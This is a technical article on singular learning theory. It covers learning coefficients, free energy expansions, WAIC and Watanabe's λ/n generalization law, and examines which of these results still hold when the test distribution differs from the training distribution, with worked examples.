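# Singular learning theory when the test distribution differs from the training distribution

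## What does singular learning theory say when training and test data match?

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s onwards using tools from algebraic geometry. Classical large-sample statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different distributions, and that the likelihood is shaped like a bell curve near the best setting. Neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations all break that assumption. Watanabe (2012) argues in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that models designed to extract hidden structure from data are naturally singular.

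For such models, the theory gives formulas for how fast the prediction error falls as the number of training examples grows. The standard formulas assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which is often untrue in practice. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the rule linking inputs to outputs the same. We need to know how the formulas work without such a shift to see which ones it affects.

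### The Bayesian set-up

Suppose that training inputs x come from a density q0(x), and that a fixed rule r(y|x) gives the probability of each output y. A parametric model is a family of candidate rules p(y|x,w), one for each parameter vector w in some set W of d-dimensional space. In a neural network, w is the list of weights. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), which is a probability density over W. After n independent examples, together Dₙ, the learner moves to the posterior:

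p(w|Dₙ) = φ(w) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) dw.

The normalizing constant Zₙ is the marginal likelihood. To predict, the learner does not pick a single best w. The Bayesian prediction averages all the candidates, each with its posterior weight:

p(y|x,Dₙ) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|Dₙ) dw.

The training loss of a parameter is its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rule:

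K0(w) = ∫ q0(x) ∫ r(y|x) log [ r(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ] dy dx.

The inner integral is never negative and is zero only when the model and the true rule agree at x. Despite its name, K0 is an average over the whole training distribution, so nobody can compute it exactly from a finite sample. The optimal set consists of the parameters that minimize K0. If some parameter reproduces r exactly, the problem is realizable, and the minimum of K0 is zero.

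### Why a network with two weights is already singular

Take the model y = abx + noise, with standard normal noise. This is a linear network with one hidden unit: the first weight b multiplies the input and the second weight a multiplies the result. Only the product ab affects the output, so the settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) are the same model. If the true slope is s, the divergence between two unit normals with means sx and abx is (ab − s)²x²/2. Writing E0 for an average over q0, one gets

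K0(a,b) = ½ E0[x²] (ab − s)².

When s is not zero, the optimal set is the hyperbola ab = s. When s is zero, it is the pair of axes a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

The Fisher information matrix measures how well the data distinguish nearby parameters. For the two-weight network, its diagonal entries are E0[x²]b² and E0[x²]a², and its off-diagonal entries are E0[x²]ab. Its determinant is therefore proportional to a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for every a and b. At every point, the weights can move in some direction without changing any prediction. Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. As n grows, the posterior of a regular model tightens into a bell curve around one point, but the posterior of the two-weight network tightens around a hyperbola or a cross,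 and no bell curve fits it however large n becomes.

### The learning coefficient

In a regular model the number d/2 controls the large-sample behaviour. The number that takes its place in a singular model comes from asking how much of the parameter space is almost optimal. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the parameters whose K0 lies within t of the minimum. As t shrinks to zero,

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1),

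where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. λ is the learning coefficient (algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold) and m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that near-optimal parameters stay plentiful as the tolerance tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give λ a reading in terms of information: it is the number of extra bits one needs to specify a near-optimal parameter after halving an already small tolerance.

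Some cases need only school calculus. Let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1.

For K = a², the condition K < t means |a| < √t, and b can be anything. So V(t) = √t, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Up to a constant, K = a²b⁴ is the training loss of y = ab²x + noise when the true slope is zero. Here K < t when |a| < √t / b². Every a in the square satisfies this if |b| < t^(1/4), and this strip contributes t^(1/4) to V(t). For larger |b|, the fraction of a-values that satisfy it is √t / b², and integrating that from b = t^(1/4) to b = 1 adds t^(1/4) − t^(1/2). The total is V(t) = 2t^(1/4) − t^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1, compared with λ = 1/2 for K = a². At t = 10⁻⁸, K < t on one ten-thousandth of the square for K = a² and on about a fiftieth for K = a²b⁴.

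The two-weight network with true slope zero has K0 proportional to a²b². For K = a²b², the same integral gives V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log 1/t), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the true slope is nonzero, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1. Counting parameters would give λ = d/2 = 1 in both cases.

In the a²b⁴ example, the posterior also favors some optimal parameters over others. The training loss is zero on both lines, a = 0 and b = 0, but the near-optimal strip has a width of order t^(1/4) around b = 0 and of order √t around a = 0. With enough data, almost all the posterior mass therefore sits near b = 0. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) restates the general fact that the posterior concentrates around the most singular part of the optimal set.

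For most models K0 is too tangled for direct integration. Here Watanabe relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of variables, possibly a different one in each of several patches, that turns K0 into a plain product of powers. In words, it unfolds a set that crosses or pinches itself until only flat coordinate planes remain, meeting at right angles. The change of variables stretches volume in some places and squeezes it in others, and one has to keep account of this. If in some patch K0 becomes u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element picks up a factor |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d), then

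λ = the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1) / (2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches,

and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain it. For a²b⁴ the loss already has the right form. The candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, and the smaller one wins.

Watanabe works through a harder case, a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of his four patches, he replaces c with a new variable u, where c = ab(bu − 1). The loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + u²), and the volume element gains a factor of |a|b². The candidates for λ are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from b, and the other patches give no smaller value. So λ = 3/4, which is half of d/2 = 3/2.

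In a regular model, this recipe always gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2, provided the prior is positive on the optimal set. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) explains that the exact shape of such a prior does not affect λ. However, λ does depend on the true rule and the input distribution, because K0 depends on both.

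### Free energy

The main theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The parameter set W must be closed and bounded with an analytic boundary, and the prior must be a smooth positive function times an analytic one. All optimal parameters must give the same predictions. Let f be the logarithm of the ratio of the best model's probability to that of the model with parameter w. The theorems require f to be analytic in w and to have finite moments up to at least the sixth under the training distribution. Close to the optimal set, the mean of f must also be at least some constant times the mean of f². This last condition always holds when the problem is realizable or regular. It can fail when the model is singular and cannot reproduce the true distribution, which is common in practice.

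The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ, minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Let Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) be the average log loss on the sample, and let w0 be any optimal parameter. Under the conditions above,

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ,

where Rₙ is a random term whose distribution settles down as n grows.

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Dividing Zₙ by the likelihood of w0 and ignoring sampling noise leaves the integral of exp(−nK0(w)) against the prior (taking the minimum of K0 as zero). Parameters with K0 well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is about as large as V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the second and third terms. Watanabe's proof must also control the noise, which requires the moment conditions.

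For a regular model, the complexity term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For the two-weight network with true slope zero, it is ½ log n − log log n, whereas the BIC penalty would be log n. The expansion describes the limit of large n and gives no bound on the remainder at a given sample size. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" for this reason.

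### The error law λ/n

The generalization error G0 is the expected divergence from the true rule to the Bayesian prediction, on new inputs from q0. Its link to the free energy is an exact identity. Adding one example to the sample multiplies the marginal likelihood by the probability that the Bayesian prediction gave to that example:

Zₙ₊₁ / Zₙ = ∫ p(yₙ₊₁|xₙ₊₁,w) p(w|Dₙ) dw = p(yₙ₊₁|xₙ₊₁,Dₙ).

Taking minus logarithms, Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ is the log loss of the prediction on the next example. Now average over all samples. The true rule itself has an unavoidable average log loss, S, and whatever exceeds S is the generalization error:

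E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] = S + G0(n).

In the realizable case Lₙ(w0) averages to S, so the expansion gives E[Fₙ] = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n and smaller terms. Subtracting successive values leaves S from the first term and λ log((n + 1)/n), which is about λ/n, from the second. The third contributes only about (m − 1)/(n log n), which vanishes next to λ/n. Hence

G0(n) = λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for terms that become negligible beside 1/n.

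*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) presents the argument in this form and rightly calls it a sketch, because a small remainder in Fₙ could still jump between n and n + 1. A result in Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) closes this gap. It states that n times the expected error converges to some limit c. The errors over the first n examples then add up to about c log n, and the identity makes that sum equal to λ log n to leading order, so c = λ.

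The derivation works because a single draw from q0 serves as both the next training example and the test case. If test inputs come from another distribution q1, the identity no longer gives the test error, and each theorem needs to be checked separately. If the problem is not realizable but the shared conditions hold, the law still holds with an added constant, the lowest value of K0, which remains however much data there is.

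Watanabe's 2022 paper compares this law with simulated errors. The model is a matrix version of the two-weight network and represents an 8 × 8 matrix of noisy data as a product AB, where A has H columns and B has H rows. The true product had rank 2, the sample size was 200, and the results were averaged over 200 trials. With H = 2, which matches the true rank, λ is 14 and the law predicts an error of 0.070. The simulated error was 0.071. With H = 6, the matrices have 96 entries, but changes to A and B cancel in 36 directions, which leaves d = 60 free parameters. Here λ is 24, less than d/2 = 30. The law predicts an error of 0.120, and the simulated error was 0.117. A formula based on d/2 would have predicted 0.150.

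The law applies to the Bayesian average over parameters, not to a single parameter chosen by maximum likelihood. According to Watanabe, the maximum likelihood estimate in singular models often diverges or generalizes much worse.

### WAIC

λ depends on the true rule, which in practice nobody knows, so λ/n is not something a practitioner can simply look up. The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, estimates the prediction loss without it:

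WAIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,Dₙ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Var_w[ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) ].

The first term of WAIC is the log loss of the Bayesian prediction on its own training examples, which tends to underestimate the loss on new data. The second term corrects for this by adding, for each example, the variance of its log-likelihood as w ranges over the posterior. Both terms need only the training data and a set of posterior samples. Under the shared conditions (with eighth moments in place of sixth), the average of WAIC over training samples equals the expected generalization loss, which is S + G0(n) in the realizable case, up to o(1/n). This is just precise enough, because the error to be measured is λ/n. The proof assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply when they differ.

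*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) restates, without assuming realizability, the guarantee that the average WAIC matches the expected loss. It credits Watanabe with a gap of o(1/n²) for the ordinary posterior, but this is too strong, and the order to rely on is o(1/n). Watanabe proved in 2010 that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation differ by a term of order 1/n². Cross-validation, on average, gives the loss for n − 1 examples, which by the λ/n law exceeds the loss for n examples by about λ/n². A direct calculation for the simplest regular model, estimating the mean of a unit normal under a flat prior, confirms the order. The average WAIC exceeds the expected loss by 1/(2n²), which is λ/n² with λ = 1/2.

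A less familiar weakness of WAIC is that it can mislead on a single sample. The generalization excess is the generalization loss minus the best parameter's loss on the population, and the WAIC excess is WAIC minus the same parameter's loss on the sample. Watanabe proved that the two excesses add up to 2λ/n, apart from negligible terms. Since neither λ nor n is random, a sample that gives unusually bad predictions also gives an unusually low WAIC excess. In the matrix simulation with H = 6, WAIC's estimate of the error averaged 0.118, almost exactly right, but it was typically off by 0.049 on a single sample.

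### Estimating λ in real networks

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few families, among them reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks. For other networks, Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient, which is the exponent in the same volume law restricted to a small ball around one parameter ŵ, a local minimum of the loss. In practice ŵ is the weight vector where training ended. To estimate it they sample parameters w from a density proportional to

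exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) |w − ŵ|² ), with β = 1/log n,

and compute

λ̂ = nβ ( average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(ŵ) ).

The γ term keeps the samples near ŵ. The factor β flattens the posterior, which damps the effect of sampling noise. The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below t grows as t^λ, then under this density u = nβt has a distribution proportional to u^(λ−1) e^(−u), whose mean is λ. Watanabe's 2012 paper contains the rigorous version for the whole parameter space.

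To draw the samples efficiently, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at each step. Their estimates agreed with the known values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. In a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero.

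*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that a bad run is hard to recognize without a known λ to compare against. Also, λ̂ describes the neighbourhood of one point reached by gradient descent, whereas the λ/n law describes an average over a posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) connects the two by treating the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a small Bayesian model. This has been useful for studying networks, but it does not prove that λ̂/n gives the trained network's error. Like λ, the local coefficient depends on the data distribution as well as the weights, so the same ŵ can have a different coefficient under q1 than under q0.

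## Which of the theorems still hold when the test distribution changes?

Much of singular learning theory describes only the training sample, so a change in the test distribution cannot affect those results. But the results about prediction error depend on the test distribution. Watanabe's 2010 paper assumes that the training examples and the test example are drawn independently from the same density.

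Watanabe's 2022 paper also derives a single density, but by a different argument. Under a model and a prior, the joint probability of the examples does not depend on their order, which means the examples are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a density q were picked at random and every example then drawn independently from it. Watanabe concludes that anyone who accepts a model and a prior has already accepted an unknown q. But when training inputs come from q0 and test inputs from q1, swapping a training example with a test example changes the joint probability, so the test examples are not part of the exchangeable sequence and the argument does not cover them.

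### The results one by one

| Result | Data it involves | Under a shift from q0 to q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume law that defines λ and m | None, only K0 and the prior | Holds, though K1 can have a different λ |
| Free energy expansion | Training sample | Holds |
| Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ is the log loss on the next example | Training sample and one more example | Holds for an added example from any source |
| G0(n) = λ/n + o(1/n) | Training sample and a test example from q0 | Holds for G0, does not give G1 |
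| Average leave-one-out loss equals the expected loss with n − 1 examples | Training sample, each example serving once as the test | Holds for the loss on q0 only |
| Average WAIC matches the expected loss up to o(1/n) | Training sample and a test example from q0 | Holds for the loss on q0 only |
| WAIC and leave-one-out differ by order 1/n² | Training sample | Holds |
| Generalization excess plus WAIC excess is 2λ/n | Training sample and a test example from q0 | Holds for the excess on q0 only |

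The λ/n law shows most clearly where the trouble starts. Let z = (x, y) be an example whose input comes from q1, and let S1 be the average log loss of the true rule on such examples. The free-energy identity applies to z as to any added example, so on average

E[F(Dₙ, z)] − E[F(Dₙ)] = S1 + G1(n).

The test error is therefore still a difference of two free energies. But F(Dₙ, z) is the free energy of a mixed sample, with n examples from q0 and one from q1, and the expansion only covers samples from a single distribution. The differences for successive sample sizes also no longer add up to a free energy, because the next training example comes from q0, not q1.

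The two-weight network y = abx + noise gives a concrete case. Suppose that training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, so that E0[x²] = 1/3, and that the true slope s is not zero. For large n, the posterior mean of the slope ab has a mean squared error of about 1/(nE0[x²]). At an input x, the divergence of the Bayesian prediction from the true rule is about x²/2 times the squared error of the slope. Averaging over the test inputs gives

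G1(n) ≈ E1[x²] / (2n E0[x²]).

When q1 = q0, the test error is 1/(2n), as the λ/n law predicts. If the test inputs are uniform on the outer half of the interval, where |x| > 1/2, then E1[x²] = 7/12 and the error is 7/(8n). If they are uniform on the inner half, the error is 1/(8n). K1 is a constant multiple of K0 in this model, so λ is 1/2 in all three cases, and knowing λ for both distributions is not enough to determine the test error.

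WAIC uses only the training data, so its average excess is about 1/(2n) in all three cases. The 2λ/n rule also fails for the outer half, where G1 is about 1.75 times G0 on every sample. The two excesses therefore add up to about 2λ/n + 0.75 G0, which varies from sample to sample because G0 does.

### Fixed inputs and dependent data

Watanabe's 2022 paper relaxes the sampling assumption in one way. In many regression problems only the outputs are random, for example because an experimenter chose the inputs. The natural test is then the loss on new outputs at the same inputs, so q1 puts equal weight on each training input. Watanabe explains that WAIC can estimate this loss if the outputs are independent, but leave-one-out cross-validation cannot. The two differ greatly when the inputs have many dimensions or when one input lies far from the rest and strongly affects the fit.

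A regular model with a single slope, unit noise and a flat prior shows the effect when 99 of the inputs equal 1 and the last equals 10. The exact expected error at these inputs is 0.0045. On average, WAIC estimates it as 0.0049 and leave-one-out cross-validation as 0.0060. Leave-one-out overestimates the error because it predicts the output at 10 from only the other 99 examples, whereas the actual prediction also uses the example at 10.

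This relaxation does not cover general covariate shift, because it requires the test inputs to be the same as the training inputs. Watanabe writes that methods for evaluating models on dependent data, such as time series, are not yet fully developed. He mentions leave-future-out cross-validation, which tests a model only on later observations, as one of several proposals.

### Three kinds of shift

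**Covariate shift within the training inputs.** Here every test input could also have appeared in training, though perhaps less often. If the problem is realizable, every optimal parameter reproduces the true rule at the training inputs, and therefore at the test inputs. The constant in the λ/n law no longer holds, but if the density ratio has a finite maximum M, the test error is at most M·G0(n) and still shrinks to zero.

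The shift does more harm when the problem is not realizable. Suppose the true rule is y = x³ + noise and the model is still the two-weight network, which can only represent straight lines through the origin. With training inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the best slope is E0[x⁴]/E0[x²] = 0.6, and the posterior concentrates where ab = 0.6. For test inputs uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, the best slope is 0.15. The test loss K1 is 0.0086 at slope 0.6 and 0.0002 at slope 0.15. More training data cannot close this gap, because it only concentrates the posterior more tightly around slope 0.6. All the theorems about the training sample and the loss on q0 still hold.

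When the test distribution q1 puts some probability where the training distribution q0 has none, the error can fail to shrink as n grows, even if the problem is realizable. Parameters that are perfect on the training inputs may disagree on the new ones, and in that case the prediction there depends on the prior, however large n is.

Suppose that the training data follow y = x + noise, but the rule changes to y = cx + noise after training. The probability of the training sample doesn't depend on c, so the posterior, the free energy and WAIC are the same for c = 1 and c = −1. But the limiting test loss is ½E1[x²](1 − c)², which is zero if c = 1 and 2E1[x²] if c = −1. Under covariate shift, the training data still provide information about the right rule, but when the rule itself changes, any prediction about the test error has to rely on an assumption that links the old rule to the new one.

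### "Unique" means unique on the training inputs

The theorems require all optimal parameters to give the same predictions, but only on inputs drawn from q0. K0 is an average over q0, so q0 determines which parameters are optimal. Two parameters count as giving the same distribution if their predictions agree except on a set of inputs that has zero probability under q0. Optimal parameters can therefore still disagree on inputs that never occur in training.

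Differences between models on inputs that have zero probability in training have no effect in the theory, for two reasons. First, in a regression problem, the theory applies to the joint density of inputs and outputs, q0(x)p(y|x,w), which is zero for every w wherever the training input density q0(x) is zero, however much the predictions differ there. Second, Watanabe's 2010 conditions place the log-ratio f, which compares the best model with the model at w, in a function space where two functions count as the same if they differ only on a set of zero probability.

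A small extension of the two-weight network shows the consequence. Let the model be

y = abx + c·max(0, x − 1) + noise,

with training inputs between −1 and 1, as before. The term with c is zero on every training input, so K0 does not depend on c. The optimal set contains every c, combined with every pair (a, b) for which ab = s. All these parameters give the same density on the training distribution, so the uniqueness condition holds. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, G0 is still about 1/(2n), and WAIC still estimates the loss on q0 correctly. At x = 2, however, the mean prediction is 2s + c, and the posterior for c is just the prior. A user who checked every condition of the theorems, and found that they held, would learn nothing about the prediction at x = 2.

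The condition that the mean of f is at least a constant κ times the mean of f² is limited in the same way. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, show that it makes the optimal distribution unique. Take two optimal parameters and let f be the log-ratio of their probabilities. Both have the same average loss, so the mean of f is zero. The condition then gives 0 ≥ κE0[f²], so f is zero except on a set of zero probability under the training distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe write that f is zero for all x, but the argument doesn't establish this.

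### When several different rules fit equally well

Nagayasu and Watanabe mainly study a different failure, in which several optimal parameters give different predictions on the training inputs. In their example, inputs are uniform between −2 and 2, and the true curve rises from 0 to 1, stays flat in the middle and falls back to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), which can rise or fall but not both. The best rising curve has a = 5.13 and b = 7.71, and its mirror image with a = −5.13 fits equally well. Nagayasu (2024), in *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, notes that this happens in particular when the data have a symmetry that the model cannot match.

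The two curves have the same average loss, but on any one sample their total log losses differ by chance, typically by an amount of order √n. The posterior odds are the exponential of that difference, so for large n nearly all the posterior mass sits on the luckier curve. The free energy then follows the smaller total. Write L0 for the lowest average log loss that any parameter attains on q0. Nagayasu and Watanabe derive

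E[Fₙ] = nL0 − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

where λ̂ and m̂ average the coefficients of the competing rules, each weighted by its chance of having the smallest loss on the sample. The number μ is the average size of the lucky advantage. For two rules it equals √(V/2π), where V is the variance under q0 of the log-ratio of their probabilities. If the expected loss has an expansion at all, taking differences of the free energy gives

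expected loss on q0 = L0 − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n).

So as the sample grows, the loss rises towards L0, the loss of the best single parameter, whereas in the standard theory it falls towards L0. The gain comes from the occasional samples that the two curves fit almost equally well. The posterior then mixes the curves and predicts better than either one alone. With unit noise, μ is about 0.17 in the sigmoid example. At n = 10,000, the loss is about 0.0009 below L0, a gap nearly nine times as large as λ/n. Nagayasu adds that it is unclear whether WAIC still selects suitable models in such cases.

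If the inputs shift, the two tied curves can have different test divergences. Suppose that the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, where the true curve is only flat or falling. With unit noise, K1 is about 0.0004 for the falling sigmoid and 0.083 for the rising one. If the prior treats a and −a alike, the posterior from a large training sample concentrates near either curve with probability one half. For almost every large sample, the test divergence is therefore near 0.0004 or near 0.083, depending on the noise in that sample. Its average over many training samples tends to about 0.042, the same as on q0.

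## How large is the test error if training data cover the test inputs?

When the training data cover the test inputs, the remaining questions are what level the test error settles at and how fast it gets there. Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007) analysed Bayesian learning under a change of distribution in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different*. Their main finding is that the test error then depends partly on small terms of the free energy, which the standard theory can ignore.

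### The shifted stochastic complexity

Stochastic complexity is another name for the free energy. The analysis compares two quantities based on its average, U0(n) and U1(n + 1). U0(n) is the average free energy of n training examples minus nS, the average total log loss of the true rule on those examples. U1(n + 1) is the same quantity for a sample of n examples from q0 followed by one from q1. The true rule has an average log loss of S1 on that last example, so the subtracted term becomes nS + S1.

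Since one added test example raises the average free energy by S1 + G1(n), subtracting the losses of the true rule leaves

G1(n) = U1(n + 1) − U0(n).

Now suppose that both quantities have large-sample expansions of the same form:

U0(n) = a0 n + b0 log n + c0 + d0/n + o(1/n),

U1(n) = a1 n + b1 log n + c1 + d1/n + o(1/n).

Putting n + 1 into the second, and using log(n + 1) ≈ log n + 1/n, gives

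G1(n) = (a1 − a0) n + (b1 − b0) log n + (a1 + c1 − c0) + (b1 + d1 − d0)/n + o(1/n).

The first two terms have to vanish. The divergence of the Bayesian prediction is never negative, and it is at most the posterior average of K1(w), because the logarithm is concave. If K1 is continuous on the closed and bounded parameter set W, it has a finite maximum there, so G1(n) cannot grow with n. Hence a1 = a0 and b1 = b0. Dropping the subscripts on these two,

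G1(n) = a + (c1 − c0) + (b + d1 − d0)/n + o(1/n).

Here a is the lowest value of K0, which is zero in a realizable problem, and b is the learning coefficient λ. Without a shift, U1 and U0 are the same function, so c and d drop out and the familiar a + λ/n remains. With a shift, c1 − c0 changes the level that the error settles at, and d1 − d0 changes how fast the error gets there. (If the multiplicity m is above 1, the expansions also contain log log n and terms in 1/log n. In a realizable problem with a finite M, these must cancel too, because the bound in the next subsection makes G1 of order 1/n.)

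The one-slope model y = wx + noise, with unit noise and a flat prior on w, shows d at work. Let A be the sum of the squared training inputs. Averaged over the noise, the divergence at an input x is exactly ½ log(1 + x²/A), which is about x²/(2A) when A is large. Since A is about nE0[x²], U1(n + 1) exceeds U0(n) by about E1[x²]/(2nE0[x²]), whereas U0(n + 1) exceeds U0(n) by about 1/(2n). The difference between these two increases is (d1 − d0)/n, so

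d1 − d0 = ½ ( E1[x²]/E0[x²] − 1 ).

If the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the test inputs are uniform on the outer half of that interval, d1 − d0 is 3/8. Adding b = 1/2 and dividing by n gives the error of 7/(8n) found earlier for the two-weight network. If the test inputs are uniform on the inner half instead, d1 − d0 is −3/8 and the error is 1/(8n).

The constant c matters when the problem is not realizable. In the earlier example, the true rule is y = x³ + noise, and the straight-line model's best slope on the training inputs is 0.6. The lowest value of K0 is a = 0.0114. When the test inputs come from the inner half of the interval, the test error tends to 0.0086, the value of K1 at slope 0.6. So c1 − c0 must be 0.0086 − 0.0114 = −0.0028.

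### Choosing a model under shift

Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a variant of stochastic complexity for choosing a model and its hyperparameters (settings such as the width of the prior) when the distribution changes in a particular way. A simple case shows why the ordinary version is not enough.

Suppose the output is pure noise and the two candidate models are a line through the origin, y = wx + noise, and a constant, y = w + noise, with the same smooth prior on w. Training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The Fisher information is 1 in both models, so their values of U0 agree up to terms that vanish as n grows, and on average the training sample gives almost no reason to prefer either. If the test inputs instead have variance 4, the test error is 2/n for the line and 1/(2n) for the constant. The shifted version distinguishes the models because d1 − d0 is 3/2 for the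 line and 0 for the constant.

U1 depends on outputs at test inputs, which a learner may not have. Later work, including *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021), looked for estimates that don't need these outputs. That paper's criterion covers weighted inference in both regular and singular models.

### A bound from the density ratio

Yamazaki and colleagues establish an upper bound on the test error under what they call a very general setting. The simple bound M·G0(n), already used above for realizable problems, has a short proof. Let D(x) be the divergence of the prediction from the true rule at input x, averaged over training samples. If the density ratio q1(x)/q0(x) never exceeds M, then

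G1(n) = ∫ q1(x) D(x) dx = ∫ [q1(x)/q0(x)] q0(x) D(x) dx ≤ M ∫ q0(x) D(x) dx = M·G0(n).

The proof only needs D(x) to be non-negative, so the bound holds for every sample size and every way of making predictions, Bayesian or not. In a realizable singular model it combines with the λ/n law to give

G1(n) ≤ Mλ/n + o(1/n).

A singular model with a small λ therefore keeps a small error under any shift with a moderate M.

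The bound can be very loose, though. The outer-half and inner-half shifts both have M = 2, so for the one-slope model the bound is 1/n for each, while the actual errors are 7/(8n) and 1/(8n). The gap widens with the input dimension. Suppose a linear regression has 20 independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1 in training and uniform on the outer half of that range in testing. The density ratios multiply, so M is 2²⁰, or about a million, but the test error is still only 1.75 times the training-distribution error, as in one dimension.

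The bound M·G0 also holds if the model cannot reproduce the true rule, because D(x) is still non-negative. The error it bounds then includes a part that no parameter can remove. People often care more about the excess error, which is the error minus that of the best available parameter, but the corresponding bound for excess error does not hold in general.

In the cubic example, the total error satisfies the bound because 0.0086 is less than 2 × 0.0114. But as n grows, the excess error on q0 shrinks to zero while the excess error on the inner half tends to 0.0086 − 0.0002 = 0.0084, so no fixed multiple of the first can bound the second for all n.

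The proof fails because the excess at a single input can be negative. Slope 0.6 fits x³ better than slope 0.15 where |x| is above about 0.61, and worse nearer to zero. Slope 0.6 is the best choice over the whole training interval because the gains outweigh the losses, but the inner half contains only inputs where it does worse. Multiplying the average excess by M does not bound the average excess on the test inputs, because the average combines positive and negative parts and the shift changes their weights by different factors.

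### Bounded ratios leave λ unchanged

Suppose now that the problem is realizable and that the density ratio also has a positive lower limit, so that it lies between ε and M at every training input. The divergence at each input is non-negative, so

ε K0(w) ≤ K1(w) ≤ M K0(w) for every w.

Both losses are zero at the same parameters. Let V0(t) and V1(t) be the prior probabilities of the parameters with K0 < t and K1 < t. If K0(w) is below t/M then K1(w) is below t, and if K1(w) is below t then K0(w) is below t/ε. Therefore

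V0(t/M) ≤ V1(t) ≤ V0(t/ε).

By the volume law, both outer terms behave like constant multiples of t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1) as t shrinks. V1 must therefore follow the same law with the same λ and m, and only the constant in front can differ. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, similarly notes that in the classical setting the theory still works if K is an analytic function multiplied by a positive factor.

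If the ratio falls to zero on some training inputs, λ can drop. Take the model

y = abx + c·max(0, x − 1) + noise,

this time with training inputs uniform between −2 and 2, a nonzero true slope and a true c of zero. The training data now determine both the slope ab and c, and λ under q0 is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, K1 does not depend on c at all, and its λ is 1/2. M is 2, so the test error still shrinks at the rate 1/n. Its coefficient, as the next formula shows, is neither 1 nor 1/2.

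### The coefficient of 1/n in regular models

In a regular realizable model, the coefficient involves two Fisher information matrices, I0 for inputs from q0 and I1 for inputs from q1. Let ŵ be the parameter at which the posterior centres and w0 the true one. Over repeated samples, ŵ scatters around w0 with covariance approximately I0⁻¹/n. For small errors, the average divergence on test inputs is ½(ŵ − w0)ᵀ I1 (ŵ − w0), and the spread of the posterior around ŵ adds only smaller terms. Averaging over samples gives

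G1(n) = Tr(I0⁻¹ I1)/(2n) + o(1/n).

The matrix I0⁻¹ measures how imprecisely the training data determine the parameters in each direction, and I1 measures how much errors in that direction matter at test time. When the training and test distributions are the same, the trace of I1I0⁻¹ is d, and the formula gives d/(2n).

For the model with c·max(0, x − 1), treating the slope and c as the two parameters gives a trace of 16/39 and a test error of about 0.21/n. Calculating λ under the test distribution and dividing by n would have given 0.5/n, more than twice as much. The test error is smaller because the training inputs extend to ±2 and so determine the slope more precisely than inputs between −1 and 1 would.

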